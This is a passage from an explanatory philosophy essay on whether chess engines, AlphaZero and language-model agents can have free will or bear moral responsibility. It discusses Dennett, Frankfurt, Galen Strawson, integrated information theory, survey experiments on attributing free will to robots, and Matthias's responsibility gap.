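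Adding chance doesn't help a manipulated agent either. De Marco and Cyr discuss versions of the manipulation cases in which the victim has a small, undetermined chance of passing out just before deciding. Determinism is then false, but most people would still think the victim isn't free. This suggests that we aren't simply reacting to determinism in these stories, so they are weaker evidence that determinism takes freedom away.

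### A robot that protects a sleeper

Another argument that a program's goals belong to its makers relies on what philosophers call derived intentionality, which is meaning or purpose that a thing gets only from someone else. For example, the word "milk" on a shopping list refers to milk only because somebody uses the list to remind herself to buy it. If a program's aim of winning is derived in the same way, then strictly speaking its users and designers have that aim and the program has none.

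Dennett gives the example of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. If its owners move it to Panama, it will accept a local coin of the same size and weight. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so whether it is now making a mistake or doing its job depends on what people want from it. Most philosophers would agree that the machine gets its purpose from people. But Dennett thinks the same reasoning applies to people too, and he uses a longer story to show it.

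Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep for the next four hundred years in a capsule. The capsule needs power and protection all that time. Even a safe place with good supplies might not stay safe, so you put the capsule inside a large robot that can move around, look for energy and avoid danger. You won't be awake to give it orders, and you can't foresee what it will face. Other people may have built similar robots, which will compete with yours for fuel or offer to cooperate. Your robot will therefore have to make its own plans, judge which of them to trust and set itself new goals as conditions change.

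Such a robot would be far more flexible than any chess program, but all its aims would derive from your wish to survive. According to the doctrine Dennett is attacking, it would only seem to want things. He points out that we are in the robot's position. Biologists describe bodies as survival machines, which natural selection has shaped to get genes into the next generation. Our hunger, fear and love of our children come from that process. If the robot's aims aren't really its own because they serve you, ours aren't really our own because they serve our genes. Dennett prefers to conclude that aims can be real even though they are derived. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) was surprised that philosophers dismissed this suggestion as too radical, since the biology behind it is uncontroversial.

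Searle would reject the comparison. In his view, natural selection is a blind process with no purposes, so it can't give us any, and genes don't want to survive as the sleeper does. The robot, unlike us, has a maker with intentions. Minds have what Searle calls intrinsic intentionality, which nobody had to give them.

Searle is right that "derived" means something different in the two cases. A shopping list gets its meaning from a person who already has thoughts about milk, while nothing in evolution has thoughts about anything. But this difference doesn't support the conclusion that the robot has no aims of its own. If an identical robot formed by accident, like Pereboom's spontaneous machine, it wouldn't have derived its aims from anyone, yet Searle still wouldn't call them intrinsic. His real objection is that the robot lacks a brain or something with equivalent powers, and that objection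 would apply no matter who had set its goals.

Dennett's comparison also doesn't fully apply to a chess program like AlphaZero, because it can't decide against winning. People can learn what natural selection shaped them to do and then decide against it, as John and Mary did when they used contraception. Dennett's robot might drift from its maker's purposes too, since it has to invent so many of its own.

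### Wanting to want to win

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt put the ability to take sides among one's own desires at the center of free will. In a 1971 paper, he distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave a drug, without wanting to take it, because she thinks the craving would help her understand them. Frankfurt was more interested in second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

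An unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. If he takes the drug, he acts against his own will in a sense that compatibilists can accept. Another addict may have the same two desires and not care which of them moves him. Frankfurt calls anyone without second-order volitions, which are desires about which desire to act on, a wanton. His examples include animals and very young children. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't ask whether to be moved by that want.

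This describes a chess engine well, if we allow that it has desires at all. During a game it may pursue an enemy pawn, then switch to attacking the king if that looks better. It makes all such changes of sub-goal in order to win. Voyager likewise replaces one Minecraft task with another under an overall goal that people assigned to it.

Samuel's checkers program is a less obvious case because it changed its preferences as well as its plans. When it reversed a feature's sign, one part of the program corrected the preferences of another, which one could describe as a simple second-order process. But it made these corrections by a fixed rule, and it couldn't change the value it placed on having more pieces. So even on this generous description, the program was a wanton about its most important aim.

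A programmer could easily add something that looked like a second-order volition by storing the sentence "I want to be moved by my desire to win" and having the engine consult it before every move. This would be as empty as Lloyd's machine that always answers "yes, yes, yes, no", because endorsing a desire means little unless one could also have rejected it. A language-model agent could write a more interesting criticism of its goal, but the criticism would count only if it changed what the agent did.

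List discusses a similar suspicion about corporations, that they are puppets of outside forces, and cites Kendy Hess's argument that they act from mechanisms of their own that respond to reasons. A company's founders give it a purpose, but its governing bodies, which are part of the company, can usually change that purpose later. The people who could change a chess engine's goal, however, aren't part of the engine.

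Frankfurt wouldn't think it matters that others set the engine's goal. De Marco and Cyr quote his view that how freely someone acts doesn't "depend on the origin of the conditions" that lead him to choose as he does. This view makes his account vulnerable to Kane's objection about *Walden Two*, where everyone wholeheartedly approves of the desires the community's founder gave them. In Pereboom's first case, Plum also approves of his murderous desire. If these people aren't free, second-order approval isn't enough for free will. But it may still be necessary, and a chess engine doesn't have it.

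Mele's description of Ernie includes another condition that AlphaZero doesn't meet. He specifies that if Ernie has any unsheddable values, meaning values he couldn't give up, they play no part in motivating his action. AlphaZero can't give up its aim of winning, and that aim motivates every move it makes. A compatibilist can therefore hold that Ernie is free, despite Diana's plan, and still deny that AlphaZero is.

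### Nobody chooses their own starting point

A critic may object that people don't choose their deepest values either. Someone who gives up an ambition because it is hurting her family relies on her love for her family, and she probably never chose that. The philosopher Galen Strawson turned this thought into an argument that nobody can be the ultimate source of their own character:

1. What you do in a given situation depends on the way you are.
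2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in the mental respects that matter.
3. To be ultimately responsible for that, you must have chosen to be that way, and you must have based the choice on values you already had.
4. But then you must also be ultimately responsible for those earlier values, which requires an earlier choice, based on still earlier values, and so on without end.
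5. Nobody can complete such a series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do.

Unlike the four-case argument, this one doesn't depend on determinism. If a chance event in your brain had given you some of your values, you wouldn't have chosen those either. Mickelson, another philosopher, thinks Mele's story supports the same conclusion. In her interpretation, Ernie lacks free will because he didn't create himself, not because the laws are deterministic. If she is right, indeterminism wouldn't give anyone free will.

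Kane's self-forming actions are meant to stop this regress. Strawson could reply that the businesswoman in Kane's example didn't choose the conscience or the ambition that pulled her in two directions. McKenna objects instead that the demand for an ultimate source only expresses what incompatibilists already believe, so it can't persuade anyone else. This is a fair point about the second step. The later steps seem only to spell out what ultimate responsibility would involve, and they make a very good case that nobody has it. A compatibilist can agree but deny that free will requires it.

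Delarivière suggests that a person's choices can become her own gradually. A small child acts on desires that she has never examined. She then begins to evaluate what she has done and revise her habits, and over the years she examines more and more of her behavior in this way. No single choice makes her the author of her character, but by adulthood her actions reflect her own assessment well enough to count as hers. Delarivière sees no reason why a machine couldn't develop in the same way.

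AlphaZero also built up its standards gradually, but it tested all of them by whether it won. A person's aims come from outside her too, but she has many of them and can use some to judge the others, even if she was given them all. She may decide out of loyalty that an ambition isn't worth pursuing, or question a loyalty because of an ambition. This difference survives Strawson's argument because it concerns what an agent can do with its aims now, not where they came from. It is also a matter of degree, and nothing in the argument rules out building a program with more of this ability.

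Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there would still be programs he couldn't beat. He had evidently asked himself whether winning was still worth the effort. AlphaGo had stopped playing competitively two years earlier because DeepMind decided to retire it.

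## Does free will require consciousness or moral responsibility?

Lee Sedol minded that there were programs he couldn't beat, but there is no reason to think that AlphaGo minded losing the fourth game of its match against him. Some philosophers consider this irrelevant to whether AlphaGo chose its moves freely, while others think that nothing can choose freely unless it is conscious.

The word "conscious" is ambiguous. Philosophers call a state access-conscious if its information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. A chess program's score for a move comes fairly close to this, since the program uses it to decide what to play. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. For example, there is something it is like to realize you have just lost your queen. The dispute about machines mostly concerns phenomenal consciousness.

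### Choosing without feeling anything

List holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. He argues that it isn't necessary using the example of a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A zombie chess player could have goals, compare moves and act on the result, so it could meet List's three conditions. He also imagines a machine that has experiences but never chooses or controls anything, which would be conscious without having free will.

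List accepts that people and other complex animals may well have both free will and consciousness. He denies only that free will logically requires consciousness. He acknowledges that he could be wrong if nothing can have goals or beliefs without being conscious, because his first condition for free will would then require consciousness. People who agree with Searle that a program's states mean nothing to it are likely to think that goals and beliefs do require consciousness.

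List also thinks that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not enough, because a responsible agent must be able to think in moral terms. A dog, for example, may choose between two paths without being able to ask whether either is wrong. So even if a chess program had free will in List's sense, it might not be morally responsible for its moves.

### Why the hardware might matter

In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) argue that free will requires consciousness, along with the ability to imagine alternatives, weigh reasons, decide, and control the resulting action. For example, a driver absorbed in music on an empty highway is conscious and in control of her car, but free will becomes relevant only when she wonders whether to turn left for home or right for a snack.

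A chess program seems to do something like weighing alternatives and deciding. Tononi and colleagues nevertheless deny that an ordinary computer could have free will, on the basis of integrated information theory, a much-disputed theory of consciousness. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. An experience exists for whoever has it, and not just for an outside observer.
2. Its physical basis must therefore be a set of parts that affects itself as a single whole. The theory measures this by dividing the set where the division makes the least difference and calculating how much is lost. If nothing is lost, the measure, φ, is zero, and there is only a collection of parts.
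3. Strictly speaking, only something that exists for itself can cause anything.
4. A digital computer taken as a whole has a φ of zero.
5. So the computer as a whole is not conscious and does not, strictly speaking, cause what it does.

Tononi and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with a system of four logic gates and a simple 117-gate computer that simulates it. The two do the same thing, but only the four gates form a whole. Making the computer larger would not change this, they say, though they leave aside quantum computers and computers whose circuits are fully modeled on the brain.

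This objection to machine free will is unusual because it doesn't depend on determinism. Tononi and colleagues think a person could be fully predictable and still free, because freedom depends on having two options in mind at once. So they would say that Kasparov chose his moves freely, but that a computer that simulated his brain perfectly and played the same moves did not.

The third step is hard to accept because it implies that a rock that rolls down a hill into an empty car doesn't, strictly speaking, cause the damage. Tononi and colleagues accept this, calling it a case of "dust causing dust", but they add that we can still say the rock caused the crash. In that everyday sense, Deep Blue's knight sacrifice helped to cause Kasparov's defeat, and List's tests for causal control require nothing stricter. Without the third step, the theory might still show that computers have no experiences,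 but it would need another argument to show that they can't choose.

### Minding the result

In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall suggest that a free agent must be able to care about things. To care about a choice, the agent must be able to feel disappointed if it turns out badly and pleased if it turns out well. A robot without feelings might evaluate its options and reason in complex ways, but it wouldn't care which option it took.

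They build on the work of Peter Strawson, Galen Strawson's father. In 1962 he argued that we should understand responsibility through "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment, gratitude and guilt that respond to the good or ill will people show each other. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you have no reason to resent it. Holding people responsible largely means being prepared to have such feelings about them. With a very small child, we mostly set resentment aside and think about how to handle the situation.

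Neither a chess engine nor an ordinary human opponent bears you ill will when taking your queen, so it would be childish to resent either of them for a good move. But if you find out that the human secretly consulted an engine, you can reasonably resent the cheating, and she may feel guilty. A programmer could make an engine display an insult after every capture, but it would make more sense to resent the programmer than the engine.

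Strawson's account explains blame better than it explains choice. Someone who never felt guilt or resentment could still fully control which opening she played. Nahmias and colleagues need their broader claim about caring to connect feeling with free will in general, and it isn't obvious that caring requires feeling. They cite the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who describes the things we care about as basic motives that many of our other desires serve. We want to keep these motives and feel a loss if they change. A program could have all of this except the feeling of loss. Dennett similarly thought that a creature without consciousness could evaluate itself and respond to reasons, and he suggested that freedom requires nothing more.

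The disagreement is therefore about why disappointment matters. If it matters because it leads us to reconsider what we are doing, a program could reconsider its actions without feeling anything. But an unconscious program can't be free if disappointment matters because it hurts, however well the program revises its plans.

### Revising one's ultimate goals

Two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran side with feeling in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of List. They distinguish three levels:

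- Functional autonomy: the system pursues fixed goals flexibly, without people guiding it as it acts.
- Strong free will: it can also revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values.
- Moral responsibility: it is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons.

They argue that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy, and that even the most advanced language models have no more than that. They think strong free will requires consciousness and the emotions Strawson described, because nothing can care about its values without feeling.

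The critique is right that AlphaZero can't revise its goals, but its argument that revising goals requires emotions is weaker. It relies on surveys by Nahmias and colleagues, which are evidence that people associate free will with emotion, not that a system without emotions couldn't use some of its aims to judge and reject another.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* also misdescribes List's position in places. It says he treats high-level descriptions of a system as convenient summaries with no causal force, but his third condition requires an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions to make the difference to its actions.

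### What people say about robots

If ordinary people would never call an unconscious machine free, List may be using the term "free will" in an unusual way. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, Shepherd (2014) tested this by asking adults recruited online to imagine machines that look, talk and act just like people. Some participants read that the machines actually feel pain, experience emotions, see colors and consciously deliberate, and others read that they do none of these things. In the story, a machine called Sal sees that a man has left his wallet in a coffee shop, and either returns it or steals it. Participants rated how much they agreed that Sal acted of his own free will.

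Nahmias and colleagues ran two similar experiments with students. In the first, 324 students read about either humans or robots doing the same everyday things. One character, for example, stands in a store holding two boxes of cereal and chooses the Corn Flakes. The students credited the robots with much less free will than the humans, although both behaved identically. In the second, students read about robots that either had feelings and sensations or only seemed to. The researchers also varied whether the robots had learned how to behave or had been programmed with everything they needed. They used eight statements to measure how much free will students attributed to the robots. Two of these were that the robots can make choices and that what they do is up to them.

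Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, varied determinism instead. In the last of their three experiments, some participants read about a humanoid machine that, given exactly the same inputs, could behave in only one way, while others read about one that could behave in several ways. A third group read that scientists could predict and steer the machine's behavior, and a fourth read that they could not.

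| Study | Participants | Descriptions compared | Free will ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd | 179 adults | Conscious or not conscious | 4.98 or 2.97 out of 6 |
| Nahmias and colleagues, second experiment | 278 students | Conscious or not conscious | Slightly higher if conscious (p = .05) |
| Nahmias and colleagues, second experiment | The same students | Learned or pre-programmed | No significant difference |
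| Björnsson and Shepherd, third experiment | 152 adults | Indeterministic or deterministic | 3.38 or 1.96 out of 7 |
| Björnsson and Shepherd, third experiment | 148 adults | Uncontrollable or controllable | 3.90 or 2.91 out of 7 |

Consciousness made a large difference in Shepherd's experiment, accounting for about 34% of the variation in the free will ratings. In the students' ratings, the figure works out at only about 1.4%. One possible reason is that Shepherd told some participants that the machines do not "consciously deliberate". "Conscious" can also mean deliberate or intentional, as Sytsma and Snater show with dictionary definitions in the supplement to their paper *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*. Some people may have taken this to mean that Sal didn't think about what to do, which would be a good reason to deny him free will whatever he felt. Nahmias and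 colleagues didn't mention deliberation in their descriptions, but they also used different participants and questions, so this may not be the whole explanation.

The small effect that Nahmias and colleagues found seemed to depend on emotion. Once they accounted for how much emotion each student thought the robots could feel, describing the robots as conscious no longer predicted the free will ratings. Whether students thought the robots could really experience sounds or smells made no separate difference. This fits the theory that free will requires caring, though the researchers didn't vary emotion separately from the rest of consciousness. The description made no significant difference to ratings of moral responsibility, whereas it did in Shepherd's experiment. Another study, *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, found that people held a robot more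 responsible if they thought it capable of emotion, but found no such effect for a computer.

Learning made no difference, which is surprising because Turing and Wiener relied heavily on it to show that machines do more than their makers tell them to. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people may assume all robots are pre-programmed, regardless of how the story describes them.

Determinism clearly lowered the ratings, but the reason is less certain. Björnsson and Shepherd also asked whether the machine's beliefs and desires could explain its behavior. Average agreement was 3.66 for the indeterministic machine and 2.54 for the deterministic one. Some participants apparently took determinism to mean that a machine's beliefs and desires have no effect on its behavior. That is a mistake, since a deterministic chess program's scores can determine its move. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence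 that people are incompatibilists. Even the indeterministic machine scored below 4, the neutral point, so participants didn't think having more than one possible future was enough for free will.

Shepherd reports that consciousness had a larger effect than determinism in an earlier experiment where he varied both. The robots in all these experiments behaved like people, so the results don't show how much the complexity of behavior matters. They do show that even fully humanlike behavior doesn't persuade everyone that a robot has free will.

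Other evidence suggests that people are reluctant to credit machines with free will. Astobiza (2024) studied whether the public believes that machines have minds and free will, and according to List, the results suggest that it broadly does not. In *Great Expectations?*, a study of what people expect from social robots, 12 respondents said that robots couldn't have a will or consciousness of their own. One wrote that "they only have the will, we impose on them", which is almost exactly what Samuel thought. Opinions may be changing as people get used to talking with language models. Shevlin (2025) writes in *Behaviourism's Revenge* that users increasingly attribute minds to AI systems, sometimes playfully and sometimes sincerely.

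If everyone in these surveys had agreed that free will requires consciousness, List would have to explain why he uses the term differently, as Shepherd says any philosopher who departs from the common view must. But we still wouldn't know whether any actual program is conscious. The researchers told participants which robots were conscious, and nobody can do that for a real machine. The common view could also be wrong. When people called whales fish, an accurate survey of their opinions would have revealed little about whales.

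### A lost wager

Whether a program chose freely and whether it deserves blame are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose Nora bets a neighbor $1,000 that her chess engine won't lose to his. In an even position, her engine compares two moves, stops searching too early and picks the worse one. It loses the game, and Nora loses her money.

McCarthy would say that the engine had a minimal kind of free will when it picked the move, and an incompatibilist would say that it had none. They can still agree that the move caused the loss, if the other move would have led to a draw. They can also agree that the engine doesn't deserve blame, because it had no information about the bet and couldn't take Nora's interests into account. Other versions of the story give different combinations of answers.

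| What happened | Was the losing move chosen? | Did it cause the loss? | Who deserves blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine compared two moves and picked the worse one | Yes, in McCarthy's sense | Yes | Nobody |
| A bug made the engine play a random legal move | No | Yes | The programmer, if careless |
| The engine compared its moves, but all of them lost | Yes, in McCarthy's sense | No | Nobody |
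| A friend played for Nora, did her best and made a mistake | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| A friend took a bribe to lose | Yes | Yes | The friend and whoever bribed her |

The friend who did her best is conscious, knows about the bet and probably feels terrible. She has as much free will as anyone, and her move cost Nora $1,000, but it would be unfair to blame her. Someone can freely choose a move that causes a loss and still not deserve blame, so not blaming the engine doesn't show that it made no choice.

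If the engine loses fairly, Nora is not to blame either, but she still has to pay because she made the bet. In the same way, the contracts in *Quoine v B2C2* bound the firms whose programs had made them.

### The responsibility gap

Nora's engine had stopped learning before she bet on it. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that keep learning while people use them create a harder problem:

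1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behavior.
2. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict what it will do.
3. So neither of them is responsible for some of its actions, and the machine isn't a responsible agent either.
4. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

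Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that our traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover everything they do.

A common reply rejects the first step. Suppose Nora's engine had picked up its bad habit from games it played online after she bought it. She couldn't have predicted the losing move, but she can still be responsible for the loss because she knew the engine was changing and bet on it anyway. Likewise, someone who leaves a gate open can be responsible for a dog bite without knowing whom the dog would bite. A firm that sells a learning machine can test it, restrict what it can do and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, says we should think of such machines as collaborating with people, who "initiate, supervise, and manage" what the machines do.

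The 2026 critique of List warns that calling AI systems free would let developers excuse themselves by saying that the system made the decision. But this would be a bad excuse even if it were true. A restaurant owner who hires an untrained cook can't escape responsibility by saying that the cook freely decided to serve raw chicken. We can therefore hold firms responsible without settling whether their programs make choices. The risk that developers will make this excuse is also no evidence about whether a program has free will.

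The reply to Matthias works well for deciding who should pay for the damage and prevent it from happening again, but it may leave a gap in blame. If everyone took reasonable care and a learning machine still caused harm that nobody could have expected, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the same can happen with a new medicine, and we don't conclude that the medicine is responsible.

According to Aalto University, Martela thinks some moral responsibility may shift from the developer to the AI agent as such systems gain more freedom, possibly in life-or-death situations. Besides Voyager, he discusses an imaginary killer drone called Spitenik. He says free will is only one of the conditions for moral responsibility. He adds that an AI system has no moral compass unless someone programs it to have one, and that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct it.

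This last point seems to count against moving responsibility away from developers. If they have to supply the drone's moral compass and they supply a bad one, we have more reason to hold them responsible for what it does. It is also unclear what holding the drone responsible would involve. Its owners could retrain it or switch it off, but people also repair or switch off faulty elevators without blaming them. A victim couldn't get compensation from the drone either, because it owns nothing.

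Martela's suggestion is more plausible for a system that can discuss what it did. Suppose a language-model agent played for Nora and knew about the bet. If it could explain why it had taken a foolish risk, recognize that this was unfair to her, and reliably play more carefully with other people's money, it would be doing much of what we want from people when we hold them responsible. Although Nora would still have to pay her neighbor, one could then reasonably say that the agent bore some responsibility for the risk it took, whether or not it felt sorry.
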